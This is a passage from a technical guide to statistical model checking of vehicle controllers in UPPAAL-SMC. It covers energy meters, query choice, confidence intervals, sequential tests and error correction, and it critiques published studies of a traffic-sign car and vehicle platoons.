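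| Part of the trip | Duration | Average speed | Coefficient (invented) | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed of 60 | 2 s | 60 | 0.5 | 60 J |
| Speeding up from 60 to 100 | 1 s | 80 | 1.0 | 80 J |
| Turning, while slowing from 100 to 80 | 1 s | 90 | 0.8 | 72 J |
| Braking from 80 to 0 | 1 s | 40 | 2.5 | 100 J |
| Total | 5 s | | | 312 J |

Consumption depends on speed as well as the coefficient, so a manoeuvre with a high coefficient can still use little energy. When braking begins at a speed of 80, the car uses 2.5 × 80 = 200 joules per second. By the time it has slowed to 10, it uses 25 joules per second, less than the 30 it used at a constant speed of 60. In a Simulink trip that Kang and colleagues report, stopping used 80 J, the least of the five manoeuvres, while speeding up used 223 J.

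The starting speed matters more because, with steady deceleration, both braking distance and energy grow with the square of the speed. In this example, a stop from 120 would take 225 J instead of 100 J. Stops from top speed therefore use the most energy, but random signs may seldom produce them.

In the model's unit of 20 ms, each coefficient has to be divided by 50, so the invariant in the braking location is:

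`energy' == 0.05 * v`

Every other location needs a rate too, because a clock runs at rate 1 wherever none is set. If the engineer forgets the rate in a single location, the meter gains 1 J per time unit there, or 50 J per second. A meter that covers only one mode must have rate 0 outside that mode. Course slides from Aalborg University use this technique to measure how long a person is idle.

The integration step also affects the computed energy. With a step of one full time unit (20 ms), the stop in the table would come out at 102 J instead of 100 J, a difference that matters only if the limit is close.

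### Choosing the query

An engineer can ask four different questions about a meter called `energy`:

| Question | Query |
|---|---|
| Does consumption stay within a limit throughout the run? | `Pr[<=3000]([] energy <= 1000) >= 0.95` |
| Does the car finish a task before it has spent its budget? | `Pr[energy<=24000](<> Trip.Done)` |
| What is the average of the highest reading in each run? | `E[<=3000; 100](max: energy)` |
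| How does consumption vary from run to run? | The second query, with a plot of its results |

Most of the car's energy requirements (R37, R38 and R40 to R44) set limits on the energy used by a single action, such as taking an image or making a turn. Checking them requires the first query, with a meter that measures one action at a time and an extra check for any lower limit.

R39 and R45 instead concern the rate. R45 requires that a stationary car use no energy for motion, which is always true in this model because the rate is a coefficient times the speed, and the speed is 0. Under R39, the energy used at constant speed "should be equal to the speed". Energy and speed have different units, so the sensible reading is that the coefficient for constant speed is 1. For both requirements, Kang and colleagues plotted a single run and recorded the result as valid.

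None of the 51 requirements limits the energy used over a whole trip, but such a limit would be natural to add. The robot has an 1,800 mAh lithium battery. At 3.7 volts, which is typical of a single cell, the battery holds about 24,000 J, so the second query uses that figure as its bound. Each run ends when the trip is complete or the meter reaches 24,000.

The meter pauses while the car is stationary, so a run may never reach this bound. One solution is to include the camera and processor, which use power even when the car is stationary. Another is to bound the run by time and put the budget in the condition:

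`Pr[<=3000](<> (Trip.Done && energy <= 24000))`

This query also requires the car to finish within 60 seconds, so the engineer has to choose a time bound long enough for the trip.

The third query estimates an average, but UPPAAL's documentation describes it as estimating "the maximal value" of an expression, which is easy to misread as a worst case. In Aalborg University's *Traffic Dilema*, a model of a commuter's journey, the average journey takes about 28 minutes, but roughly 3% of journeys take more than 60. An average is useful mainly for comparing two controllers.

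When a query bounds energy, UPPAAL-SMC can plot the share of runs that finish the task within each amount of energy. An engineer can use this plot to choose a battery, for instance by reading off how much energy is enough for 95% of trips. UPPAAL's *SMC Case Studies* includes such a plot for two Bluetooth devices trying to make contact, where a successful reply uses at least 2,400 energy units.

### R42: the energy of a stop

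R42 requires that stopping the car take between 1 and 1,000 J. Kang and colleagues checked it with the third query, which averages the highest reading from each run, using 100 runs of 60 seconds. The average was about 400 J, and 63% of the runs fell between 300 and 600 J. They mark R42 as valid in their results table but omit it from their list of requirements that hold with probability 0.95.

Neither figure shows that every stop stays within the limits. The following invented results would produce both:

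| Runs | Highest reading in each |
|---|---|
| 32 | 275 J |
| 63 | 400 J |
| 5 | 1,200 J |

The average is exactly 400 J and 63% of the runs are between 300 and 600 J, but five runs exceed the upper limit. A histogram of all 100 readings could rule out this case, but it could not test the lower limit, because a run's highest reading does not show its smallest stop.

It is also unclear what the 400 J measures, since it is five times the 80 J that a stop took in the Simulink trip. The meter may have kept its reading from one stop to the next, so that the highest value in a run was the total for all its stops. Stops from higher speeds could also explain the difference.

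Whether the meter resets affects the verdict. If a car makes five stops of 250 J each, every stop meets R42, but a meter that never resets reaches 1,250 J and the car fails. A pass on the upper limit would still be sound, since no single stop can use more than the total. However, the car can wrongly pass the lower limit, because after one normal stop the total stays above 1 J however little the later stops use.

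An observer for R42 therefore has to measure each stop separately:

1. It waits in Idle, where its meter e has rate 0.
2. When the car starts to brake, the observer resets e and moves to Braking, where e grows at the braking rate.
3. When all four wheels have stopped, it moves to Check, a committed location.
4. It goes to Fail if e is below 1 or above 1,000. Otherwise it returns to Idle.

The query is:

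`Pr[<=3000]([] not (BrakeEnergy.Fail || (BrakeEnergy.Braking && e > 1000))) >= 0.95`

The second condition detects a car that exceeds 1,000 J without ever stopping. As with the timing requirements, a companion query should confirm that the runs contain stops.

### R37 and R38: the missing lower limit

The camera should use between 1 and 3 J to take an image (R37), and sign recognition between 1 and 5 J to process it (R38). The published query for R37 tests only the upper limit:

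`Pr[<=3000]([] Camera.CamExec_en <= 3) >= 0.95`

The query for R38 has the same form, with an upper limit of 5. A camera whose measured energy use was zero would pass. That could happen if the camera never took an image or if the engineer forgot to connect the meter to it. Adding a lower limit is a good way to catch such mistakes.

The observer for R42 tests the lower limit in Check because that limit applies only once the action is complete. The meter starts at 0, so adding `>= 1` to the "always" condition would make it false from the beginning of every run. The same observer works for R37 and R38 with the events and limits changed.

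R40 and R41, which allow 1 to 270 J for a left or right turn, have the same gap. They also share one query and one turning meter, so the result can't show which direction caused a failure. The published queries are sufficient for R43 and R44 if the meter covers one action at a time, because the lower limit is 0 and the meter never falls.

Energy checks can be slow, probably because the tool has to advance the energy equations in small steps. Kang and colleagues' "always" queries for R37, R38, R40, R41, R43 and R44 each took 12 to 14 minutes, and the one for R42 took more than 32 minutes, whereas the observers for R46 to R49 took about a second each.

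### Energy studies of other vehicle models

Three other studies started from EAST-ADL descriptions and used similar queries. Their results show that an average can be far from the worst case, and that the choice of operator can make a result meaningless.

In their study of three cooperating vehicles, Kang and colleagues required braking to take less than 30 kJ. They used the same order of coefficients as for the traffic-sign car. The highest reading averaged 7,944 J over 100 runs, with a margin of 1,172 J. But in a run that they plotted separately, a single stop took 18,330 J, more than twice the average. Both values are below the limit, but a limit of 15 kJ would also have looked safe from the average alone. The stronger evidence for this requirement is an exhaustive check with Simulink Design Verifier, which proved that braking energy stays below 30 kJ in their Simulink model.

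In *Statistical Analysis of Resource Usage of Embedded Systems Modeled in EAST-ADL*, Marinescu, Enoiu and Seceleanu examined the energy used by computation in a prototype brake-by-wire system. Four software components run on the same electronic control unit, and the design gives each one a consumption rate, from 7 to 19 energy units per time unit. A monitor automaton tracks which component is active and increases a shared energy meter at that component's rate.

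Their main query has an energy bound:

`Pr[energy<=100](<> Monitor.End)`

Over 1,843 runs, the components used between 88.35 and 89.67 units of energy before finishing, with a mean of about 89. A second query averaged the highest reading from each of 2,000 runs and gave 89.0019. Marinescu and colleagues call this the worst-case analysis, but some runs in the first query used more, up to 89.67 units.

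Memory was also treated as a resource. Each component adds its memory to a counter when it starts and subtracts it when it finishes, so the counter should end at 0. The query checked whether the counter was 0 at the end of the run (`Monitor.End and memory==0`), and the estimated probability was close to 0 because the brake controller had a memory leak. Testing a value at the end of an action, as the observer for R42 does, found a fault that an upper limit on memory could easily have missed.

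In a related study, *Automatic Test Generation for Energy Consumption of Embedded Systems Modeled in EAST-ADL*, Marinescu, Enoiu and colleagues generated tests from simulated runs, using a brake-by-wire prototype from Volvo Group Trucks Technology. They simulated 50 runs and recorded the input signals and energy consumption over time, so that each run could serve as a test with a known expected result. They picked two test suites at random and a third to represent the worst case.

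To set the worst-case level, they averaged the highest reading over 100 runs and obtained 447.2 units. They then estimated the probability that consumption stays within this level:

`Pr[t<=50](<> energy<=447.22)`

The result was between 0.9 and 1, but the query can't fail because it uses "eventually" (`<>`) and the meter starts at 0, so every run satisfies the condition immediately. With "always" (`[]`) instead, the probability would probably be much lower, since 447.2 is an average and some runs must reach or exceed it.

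The researchers then planted five faults in the model by changing its energy rates or constants. A test suite detected a fault if the energy differed from the expected value by more than 2 units at some point.

| Test suite | Faults detected |
|---|---|
| First random suite | 4 of 5 |
| Second random suite | 3 of 5 |
| Worst-case suite | 3 of 5 |

The worst-case suite did no better than the random ones. Marinescu and colleagues suggest that tests with varied energy consumption may find more faults. That is plausible, but the number of faults found differs by only one between suites, even between the two random ones. All three suites missed the fault in components that use little energy, where a change is unlikely to exceed the 2-unit threshold.

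### Rates that nobody measured

In all of these studies, the engineers supplied the consumption rates, so the results, given in joules or energy units, are only as accurate as those rates. For the traffic-sign car, braking energy is proportional to the braking coefficient. If the true coefficient were 2.5 times the one in the model, the average of 400 J would become 1,000 J, and many runs would exceed the limit.

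A rough calculation suggests that the car's coefficients don't describe the real robot. The five manoeuvres in the Simulink trip used 716 J over roughly seven or eight seconds, an average of almost 100 watts. At that rate, a 24,000 J battery would be empty in about four minutes. Two cells would double that time, but the consumption would still be heavy for a small robot.

Adding random variation to a rate doesn't necessarily represent uncertainty about its true value. Marinescu and colleagues let their rates vary by up to 10% in either direction, yet the total varied by less than 1%. The tool probably drew new values repeatedly during each run, so high and low values cancelled out. If all four rates were 10% too low in the design, the true total would be about 98 units, close to the budget of 100, but no run in the study came near that total.

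To represent a coefficient that is unknown but constant, the model should draw it once at the start of each run and then keep it:

`kBrake = 0.045 + random(0.01);`

This gives the invented braking coefficient of 0.05 a tolerance of 10%. The range still needs a basis, preferably a measurement. The engineer can record the battery's voltage and current during stops from several speeds, calculate the energy of each stop, and divide it by the braking distance. If the result changes with speed, a single coefficient is not enough. For a vehicle with regenerative braking, which returns energy to the battery, the formula would also need to allow a negative rate during braking. The meter's final reading may then be lower than its peak.

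## How many runs a verdict needs and what its interval means

More runs reduce only sampling error, which is the difference between the share of successes in the simulated runs and the true probability in the model. They can't correct a consumption rate that the engineer guessed wrongly. The tool expresses sampling error as an interval when it estimates a probability, and it limits the risk of a wrong verdict when it answers a threshold query.

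### The Clopper–Pearson interval

If a requirement holds in 36 out of 36 runs, the best single estimate of its probability is 1. But a controller that meets the requirement with probability 0.95 would also produce 36 straight successes about 16% of the time. The textbook margin of error, 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n), misses this uncertainty because it is zero when the observed share p is 1.

UPPAAL computes the interval with the Clopper–Pearson method, which keeps every probability that could plausibly have produced the observed number of successes. At a confidence level of 1 − α, it excludes a value as too low if the chance of getting at least that many successes would be below α/2, and as too high if the chance of getting at most that many would be below α/2.

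For n successes in n runs, the calculation is short. A model with probability p produces this result with probability pⁿ, so the lower limit is the p for which pⁿ = α/2:

lower limit = (α/2)^(1/n)

The upper limit is 1. At 95% confidence, α/2 is 0.025, so 36 successes give a lower limit of 0.903 and 72 give 0.950. When some runs fail, the limits come from the beta distribution, which most spreadsheets include. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, give the formula for s successes in n runs:

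lower limit = B(α/2, s, n − s + 1)
upper limit = B(1 − α/2, s + 1, n − s)

where B(q, a, b) is the value below which a share q of the beta distribution with parameters a and b lies.

| Runs | Failures | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0 | 0.903 to 1 |
| 72 | 0 | 0.950 to 1 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.964 to 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.946 to 0.9997 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.887 to 0.984 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.935 to 0.963 |

In the first row, all 36 runs succeeded, but a true probability of 0.92 is still plausible, so the result does not establish that the requirement holds with a probability of at least 0.95. The last two rows have the same share of successes, but the one with ten times as many runs has an interval about a third as wide.

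The 95% confidence level describes the method rather than any one interval. If many engineers each simulated the same model afresh and calculated an interval, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true probability. An engineer with a single interval can't tell whether it contains the true probability.

### Runs for a given precision

The precision ε is the permitted half-width of the interval. An older formula, the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound, gives a sufficient number of runs from ε and α alone:

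N = ln(2/α) / (2ε²)

For α = ε = 0.05, this is 738 runs, whatever the true probability. Halving ε for a more precise estimate quadruples the number of runs, while reducing α from 0.05 to 0.01 for higher confidence adds only 44%.

Bulychev and colleagues describe this bound as the tool's estimation method in 2012. According to UPPAAL's changelog, version 4.1.15 replaced it with Clopper–Pearson on 19 April 2013, except in the version that distributes runs over several computers. The new method needs fewer runs because it uses the fact that each run is either a success or a failure. UPPAAL's *Confidence Intervals* gives these figures for the default settings, α = ε = 0.05:

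| Method | True probability near 0 or 1 | True probability near 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chernoff–Hoeffding | 738 runs | 738 runs |
| Clopper–Pearson | 72 runs | up to 411 runs |

The figure of 72 does not quite fit the definition of ε as a half-width. After 36 straight successes, the interval is less than 0.1 wide, so its half-width is already under 0.05. It takes 72 straight successes to bring the lower limit within 0.05 of the observed share, 1. Two published checks with "ε = 0.05" may therefore rest on different numbers of runs, so a reader needs the run count as well as ε.

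The same page mentions the "rule of three", by which 30 straight successes give an interval from 0.9 to 1. This shortcut puts the whole 5% risk on the lower side. The Clopper–Pearson interval puts half of it on the upper side, so its lower limit after 30 successes is 0.884.

### Testing a threshold

A query that ends in `>= 0.95` uses a different procedure, Wald's sequential probability ratio test. It needs a margin δ around the threshold. With δ = 0.01, the test compares two hypotheses, that the true probability is 0.96 and that it is 0.94. After s successes and f failures, it calculates how much better the first hypothesis explains the results:

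ratio = (0.96ˢ · 0.04ᶠ) / (0.94ˢ · 0.06ᶠ)

Each success multiplies the ratio by 0.96/0.94, or about 1.021. Each failure multiplies it by 0.04/0.06, or about 0.667. With both error rates at 0.05, the test stops with a pass when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19, and with a fail when it drops to 1/19. Taking logarithms turns the condition for a pass into a sum:

0.02105 · s − 0.4055 · f ≥ 2.944

Without failures, a controller passes after 140 successes (2.944/0.02105, rounded up). Each failure adds 0.4055/0.02105, or about 19, to the number of successes required, so a controller that has failed five times passes after 237 successes in total. If the first eight runs all fail, the verdict is a fail.

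The number of runs depends on how far the true probability is from the threshold. Wald's approximations give these averages:

| True probability | Verdict | Average runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Almost always fail | 140 |
| 0.94 | Fail in about 95% of tests | 580 |
| 0.95 | Pass in a little under half of tests | 1,000 |
| 0.96 | Pass in about 95% of tests | 660 |
| 0.99 | Almost always pass | 180 |
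| 1 | Always pass | 140 |

The error rates of 0.05 do not apply when the true probability is between 0.94 and 0.96. In this indifference region, the engineer accepts either verdict. A controller with a true probability of 0.945 misses the requirement but has a fair chance of passing, and the tool's output does not show that this has happened.

*On Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Model Checking* (Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues, 2014) reports the results of running each of several tests 1,000 times on simulated coin tosses. With a threshold of 0.5, a true probability of 0.6 and a margin of 0.1, Wald's test was right 95% of the time and needed 37 tosses on average. A fixed-sample test based on the normal distribution needed 258, and one based on the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound needed 600. But when the true probability was 0.501 and the margin was much too large, Wald's test did no better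 than guessing.

For a safety requirement, the engineer can move the indifference region so that it lies entirely on the safe side of the required probability. If the query says `>= 0.96` and δ stays at 0.01, the two hypotheses become 0.97 and 0.95. A controller below 0.95 then has at most about a 5% chance of passing. A good controller needs 142 straight successes instead of 140, although each failure now adds about 25 to the successes required. However, a controller at 0.955, which meets the requirement, will often fail the test.

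UPPAAL's *Options Menu* has separate settings for the lower and upper margins and for the two error rates, so users can set a stricter limit on false passes than on false fails. The upper hypothesis must stay below 1. With a threshold of 0.99 and a margin of 0.01, it would equal 1, and a single failure would reduce the ratio to zero.

A confidence interval can also test a requirement against a threshold such as 0.95. The requirement passes if the whole interval lies above 0.95 and fails if the whole interval lies below it. If the interval contains 0.95, the result is inconclusive. This method usually takes more runs than Wald's test, but near the threshold it tends to give an inconclusive result where Wald's test would accept or reject the requirement.

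### Two different 0.95s

In the traffic-sign study, the threshold and the tool's default confidence level are both 0.95, but they are unrelated. The threshold means that the car may break the requirement in at most 5% of runs, whereas the confidence level limits how often the analysis would give the engineer a misleading result, to at most 5% of the times it is repeated.

The error rates and the threshold can be changed independently. If the engineer reduces both error rates from 0.05 to 0.01, a perfect controller needs 219 straight successes to pass instead of 140. The verdict becomes more reliable, but the car may still fail in one run out of 20. If the engineer instead keeps the error rates at 0.05 and raises the threshold to 0.99, with a margin of 0.005, a pass takes 292 straight successes, and each failure adds 109 to the successes required. The car may then fail in only one run out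 of 100.

Multiplying the two numbers makes no sense either. "At least 0.95 with 95% confidence" does not mean a probability of 0.90.

### Stopping when the interval looks narrow enough

If a query doesn't specify the number of runs, UPPAAL recalculates the Clopper–Pearson interval as the runs come in and stops when the interval is narrow enough. This saves time, but Budde and colleagues point out that it breaks the guarantee of 95% coverage, which applies to a number of runs chosen in advance. Here the results determine when the simulation stops, and a chance streak in them can narrow the interval early.

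For example, suppose the true probability is 0.90 and the tool stops as soon as the 95% interval is at most 0.1 wide.

- If the first 36 runs all succeed, it stops with an interval from 0.903 to 1, which misses the true value. This happens in 2.25% of analyses.
- If exactly one of the first 36 runs fails and the next 18 succeed, it stops after 54 runs with a lower limit of 0.901, which also misses. This happens in another 1.35%.

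In total, 3.6% of analyses give an interval that is too high, more than the 2.5% allowed on that side. The excess is small in this case, but errors on that side are dangerous because they make the controller look better than it is.

Budde and colleagues calculated that, with ε = 0.05, this procedure's 90% intervals have less than 90% coverage for some true probabilities. Like UPPAAL, most of the ten tools they surveyed that can run until they reach a given precision did not use a method with a guarantee by default. The two that did used inefficient methods.

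The problem gets worse the longer someone keeps rechecking the result. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, prove that for some true probabilities, an ordinary interval recalculated after every run is certain to eventually exclude the true value. UPPAAL's rule eventually stops, so its error is much milder. Still, an engineer who adds runs by hand until a result looks right increases the risk that the interval excludes the true value.

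The simplest remedy is to put the number of runs in the query:

`Pr[<=3000; 9701]([] not Observer.fail)`

If the number of runs is fixed in advance, the Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true probability with at least the stated confidence. For ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, Budde and colleagues give a worst case of 9,701 runs, which occurs when half of the runs succeed. After 9,701 runs, the interval is at most 0.02 wide, and it is much narrower if nearly all runs succeed. The Okamoto bound, which is the Chernoff–Hoeffding formula for yes-or-no results, requires 18,445 runs.

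An engineer who expects a probability close to 1 can avoid most of these runs with a pilot study. Budde and colleagues describe a two-step method that uses part of the permitted error for a rough first interval, then sizes the main sample for the worst case inside it. Suppose the engineer allots 0.01 of the permitted 0.05 to a pilot of 200 runs, and all of them succeed. The pilot interval then has a lower bound of 0.974. If the true probability is 0.974, a new sample of about 1,200 runs should reach ε = 0.01 with the remaining error of 0.04.

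The engineer can also check the results several times, provided the checks are planned in advance and α is divided among them. With checks after 500, 1,000 and 2,000 runs, each interval uses α = 0.05/3, or about 0.017. The chance that any of the three intervals misses the true probability is then at most 5%, so the engineer can stop as soon as one is narrow enough.

A confidence sequence goes further and gives an interval that is valid after every run. One version that Kueffner and colleagues discuss predicts each run from the previous ones. It excludes a candidate probability once these predictions have explained the results 1/α times better than the candidate does. If the predictions start from a uniform guess, n straight successes give a lower limit of

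(α / (n + 1))^(1/n)

At α = 0.05, the interval's lower bound reaches 0.95 after 158 straight successes instead of 72. In exchange, the engineer may check the result at any time and stop for any reason.

### Averages and rare large values

A fixed number of runs does not guarantee the interval for a query such as `E[<=3000; 100](max: energy)`. According to UPPAAL's documentation, the tool uses Student's t-distribution for averages. The interval is the observed mean plus or minus t · s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the readings, n is the number of runs, and t is about 2 for 100 runs. This formula assumes that the mean of many readings roughly follows a bell curve. That assumption fails when a few rare readings are very large, because a sample may contain none of them.

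Budde and colleagues give an example in which, in effect, one run in 1,000 yields the value 1,000 and all others yield 0, so the true average is 1. In an analysis of 500 runs, there is a 61% chance that every run yields 0. The standard deviation is then zero, and the interval shrinks to the single point 0. In their experiment, the closely related normal interval contained the true average only about 39% of the time, at a nominal confidence of 95%. Student's t would not help, because it multiplies the same standard deviation of zero.

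Student's t intervals are usually more reliable on ordinary models. Budde and colleagues also tested them on 44 combinations of models and settings from a standard benchmark collection, with 1,000 runs per analysis and 5,000 repetitions. The intervals contained the true average 94.7% of the time overall and 90.2% in the worst case. In nine of the 44 combinations, they contained it less often than intended, by more than chance would explain. These intervals are therefore a reasonable guide for comparing two controllers, but not a guarantee, especially if a rare event, such as a stop from top speed, accounts for most of the energy use.

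The alternative that Budde and colleagues recommend is the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. It covers the whole distribution of the readings at once. For every energy level, the engineer calculates the share of runs at or below that level. With probability 1 − α, all the true shares lie within Δ of the observed ones, where

Δ = √(ln(2/α) / (2n))

For 100 runs at 95% confidence, Δ is 0.136. To get a lower limit for the average, the engineer replaces the highest 13.6% of the readings with the smallest possible value, and for an upper limit, the lowest 13.6% with the largest possible value.

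The invented readings used for R42 above (32 readings of 275 J, 63 of 400 J and 5 of 1,200 J) show the difference. Suppose no reading can exceed 2,000 J.

| Method | 95% interval for the average |
|---|---|
| Student's t | 362 to 438 J |
| Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz | 306 to 634 J |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 128 to 672 J |

Hoeffding's inequality also gives a guaranteed interval, but it always contains the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz interval and can be twice as wide. Both methods need a true maximum, not just the largest reading so far. If the lowest maximum the engineer can justify is 12,000 J, the upper limit in the second row rises to about 1,990 J, while the lower limit stays at 306 J. Without a maximum, only the lower limit remains, which is a weakness for energy requirements because the upper limit usually matters most.

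The inequality is more useful for the distribution itself. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) uses it to estimate quantiles, such as the amount of energy that is enough for 95% of trips, and averages over one tail of the distribution. A single set of runs supports all of these estimates together, without dividing α among them. The confidence level of the curves that UPPAAL plots applies to only one histogram column at a time, so someone who picks a battery size after looking at the whole curve needs the wider band that the inequality gives.

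The band gives no upper limit for the 95% quantile until Δ falls to 0.05, which takes 738 runs. For a single threshold chosen in advance, Clopper–Pearson gives a tighter bound. In the example, 95 of 100 readings are below 1,000 J. The lower bound on the true share is 0.887 with Clopper–Pearson and 0.814 with the band.

### Many requirements at once

If an engineer estimated a probability for each of Kang and colleagues' 51 requirements at α = 0.05, up to 51 × 0.05 = 2.55 intervals would miss the true probability on average. The real number would probably be lower, since Clopper–Pearson intervals with a fixed number of runs usually contain the true value more than 95% of the time. Even so, a table of 51 results labelled "95% confidence" is likely to contain at least one wrong interval. The chance would be 93% if every interval had exactly 95% coverage and the errors were independent.

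The standard correction divides α by the number of results. Each requirement gets

α = 0.05/51 ≈ 0.00098

and the chance that any of the 51 intervals is wrong is then at most 5%. This holds even if the errors are related, for example because all the queries use the same model. The correction costs less than one might expect, because the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of 1/α:

| | α = 0.05 | α = 0.05/51 |
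|---|---|---|
| Straight successes for a lower limit of 0.95 | 72 | 149 |
| Straight successes to pass `>= 0.95` with δ = 0.01 | 140 | 330 |
| Chernoff–Hoeffding runs for ε = 0.05 | 738 | 1,525 |

Roughly twice the work thus makes each individual error 51 times less likely. For the threshold test, the second column reduces both error rates.

The shares need not be equal. An engineer could give 0.01 to R34, the stopping deadline, and split the remaining 0.04 among the other 50 requirements. The shares must add up to 0.05, and the engineer must set them before seeing any results.

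Repeating a query has the same effect as adding requirements. Suppose a controller's true probability of meeting a requirement is 0.94, which gives it a 5% chance of passing the threshold test. If the engineer runs the test five times with new random numbers and keeps the best result, the chance of a pass rises to about 23%. A failed query is a reason to examine the failing runs. After a change to the model, the test has to start again from zero, and the report should mention the earlier failure.

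### Choosing and reporting the parameters

1. **Set the threshold from the requirement.** Decide how often the car may break it, then choose the margin. If a controller just below the threshold must not pass, place the whole indifference region above it.
2. **Choose the type of query.** Decide between a threshold test and an estimate. For an average, find out whether a maximum is known.
3. **Divide the permitted error.** Count all the results that will appear in the report, including planned intermediate looks, and give each a share of α.
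4. **Fix the number of runs for every estimate.** A few trial runs show how long each one takes. Leave them out of the final count. Very rare failures need far more runs than the numbers in this section.
5. **Run each query once.** Check that the tool carried out the number of runs requested, and keep every result, including the failures.
6. **Report enough for someone else to recalculate the interval.** This means the exact query, the tool version, the number of runs and successes, and all the statistical settings. The version matters because a 2023 pre-release of UPPAAL 5.0 corrected how the tool counted successful runs in some probability queries.

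For R34, an invented but complete entry could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Query | `Pr[<=3061; 1000]([] (not pending \|\| x <= 60))` |
| Tool | UPPAAL 5.0.0 |
| Runs | 1,000, fixed in advance |
| Successes | 1,000 |
| Runs with at least one stop sign | 1,000 |
| Error share | 0.05/51 |
| Interval | 0.992 to 1 |
| Earlier attempts | None |

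## What published checks of vehicle controllers found

Four published studies give enough detail to compare. Kang and colleagues published two of them in 2018, one on the traffic-sign car and one on three cooperating vehicles. Bernardeschi, Fagiolini and colleagues, a group around the University of Pisa, wrote the other two about platoons, in which vehicles follow one another closely under shared control. *Statistical model checking of a dynamic vehicle platoon* (2026) estimates how often a platoon collides on different road surfaces. *Statistical Model Checking for the Analysis of Attacks in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* examines what happens when one vehicle sends false data about its own movement.

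| | Traffic-sign car | Cooperating vehicles | Platoon on different roads | Platoon with false data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Surroundings | Random signs | Signs, a driver, radio messages | Four road surfaces, a leader that changes speed at random times | Random driving patterns and network delays |
| Bound | 3,000 units (60 s) | 3,000 units | 300 s | 40 s |
| Confidence | 95% | 95% | 97% | 95% |
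| Runs per verdict | Not stated | Not stated | 138 to 1,271 where stated | Not stated |
| Main omission | Misread signs | Vehicle length | Radio delays, hard braking | Anything later than 10 s after the false data starts |

### A stop sign in the middle of a turn

The clearest fault in the traffic-sign car involved R16, the rule for a stop sign in the middle of a turn. In the failing run from Simulink Design Verifier, the car detects a left-turn sign at 3 seconds and a stop sign at 4 seconds, then switches to stop mode and brakes all four wheels equally. At 5 seconds the left wheels have stopped but the right wheels are still moving. The UPPAAL-SMC run ends the same way. The right wheels speed up for the turn while the left wheels hold their speed, so equal braking stops the left wheels first. A real car in this state would keep turning left after the controller had begun to stop it.

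Kang and colleagues let the car finish the turn first. This changed the requirement as well as the model, so their "valid" result applies to a different rule from the one that failed. They could have kept the original rule by having the car brake each side in proportion to its speed. For example, with the left wheels at 40 and the right wheels at 80, the right side would brake twice as hard and both sides would stop together.

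The repair also makes the stopping deadline harder to meet. R34 allows 1,200 ms from the stop sign to standstill, while a turn takes 800 to 1,500 ms. If the sign appears just as a turn begins, the car has at most 400 ms left for braking, and in a turn longer than 1,200 ms the deadline passes before braking starts. Both requirements still passed, but the observer for R34 is named BrakeExec, so it may time only the braking and not the wait before it.

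The query printed for R16 would not have exposed the original fault. It requires the controller to be in its stop state but does not check the wheel speeds, so the refutation in UPPAAL-SMC probably came from another query or from a plot. The statistical query for R25 is also too weak. The requirement is that all four wheel speeds are 0 once the car has fully stopped, but the query only requires them to be equal, so a car with every wheel at 30 would pass. The formula for Simulink Design Verifier does require 0, and the verifier proved it.

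### What "valid" cost

Most of the car's functional requirements passed in both tools, at very different speeds.

| Requirements | What they check | UPPAAL-SMC | Simulink Design Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1–R9 | A sign leads to the right mode | 0.1–0.2 s | 6–9 min |
| R24 | Braking ends with all wheels at 0 | 4 min | 1.1 min |
| R30, R31 | In a turn, the inner wheels are no faster than the outer ones | About 0.1 s | 31 and 49 min |

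For these requirements, the Simulink Design Verifier result is stronger evidence than the statistical result because it covers every run of the Simulink model. The statistical result is mainly a cross-check on the second model.

With a margin of 0.01, a pass needs at least 140 runs, so a check that finishes in 0.12 seconds takes less than a millisecond per 60-second run. The energy checks, which involve differential equations, took far longer, so the fast checks may have used a version of the model without these equations. Kang and colleagues do not say whether every query ran on the same version.

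They also used individual runs as evidence. They used a single Simulink run of about nine seconds to validate 14 of the requirements from R8 to R34. In that run, the car speeds up after a minimum-speed sign, ignores a "go straight" sign, slows down for a speed limit of 100 and finally stops. Such a run is a good check that the model behaves sensibly, but it tests most of the rules only once.

### Speed limits and the failed R28

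Each comparison query for the speed limits passes if the front left wheel is at least as likely to stay well clear of the limit throughout a run as to stay just inside it.

| Requirement | Well clear of the limit | Just inside the limit | Verdict | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R26, maximum 100 | At most 90 | Above 90, up to 100 | Valid | 17.3 min |
| R27, maximum 120 | At most 110 | Above 110, up to 120 | Valid | 0.2 min |
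| R28, minimum 70 | At least 80 | Above 70, up to 80 | Invalid | 2.5 min |
| R29, minimum 80 | At least 90 | Above 80, up to 90 | Valid | 21.9 min |

Kang and colleagues do not explain why R28 failed when R29 passed. A likely reason is that the car meets eight or nine stop signs in a 60-second run, and its wheel speed falls to 0 at each stop. Under a maximum limit, a stationary car satisfies "at most 90" and violates "above 90", which makes R26 and R27 more likely to pass. Under a minimum limit, a stationary car violates both conditions. If the limit stays in force during a stop, almost every run fails both, and the verdict depends on a few unusual runs. R28 and R29 could then get different verdicts even though the controller handles the two limits the same way.

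A useful minimum-speed check would need a threshold, time for the car to speed up, and an exemption for when it is stopping or turning.

### The interval for R51

R51 limits the delay from the camera to the sign code to 500 ms. For this requirement, Kang and colleagues report a probability between 0.9 and 1 at 95% confidence, but no verdict.

This interval fits a small batch in which every run passed, though that is an inference because they give no run count for it. An upper limit of exactly 1 means that no run failed, unless rounding produced it, and 36 straight successes give a lower limit of 0.903. The 100 simulations that they ran separately for each requirement would have given 0.964. On this reading, the true probability could be 0.91, so the result does not show that R51 holds with a probability of 0.95, although they include it among the requirements that do. The check took 11.8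 minutes, or about 20 seconds per run if there were 36, so another 12 minutes could have raised the lower limit to 0.95.

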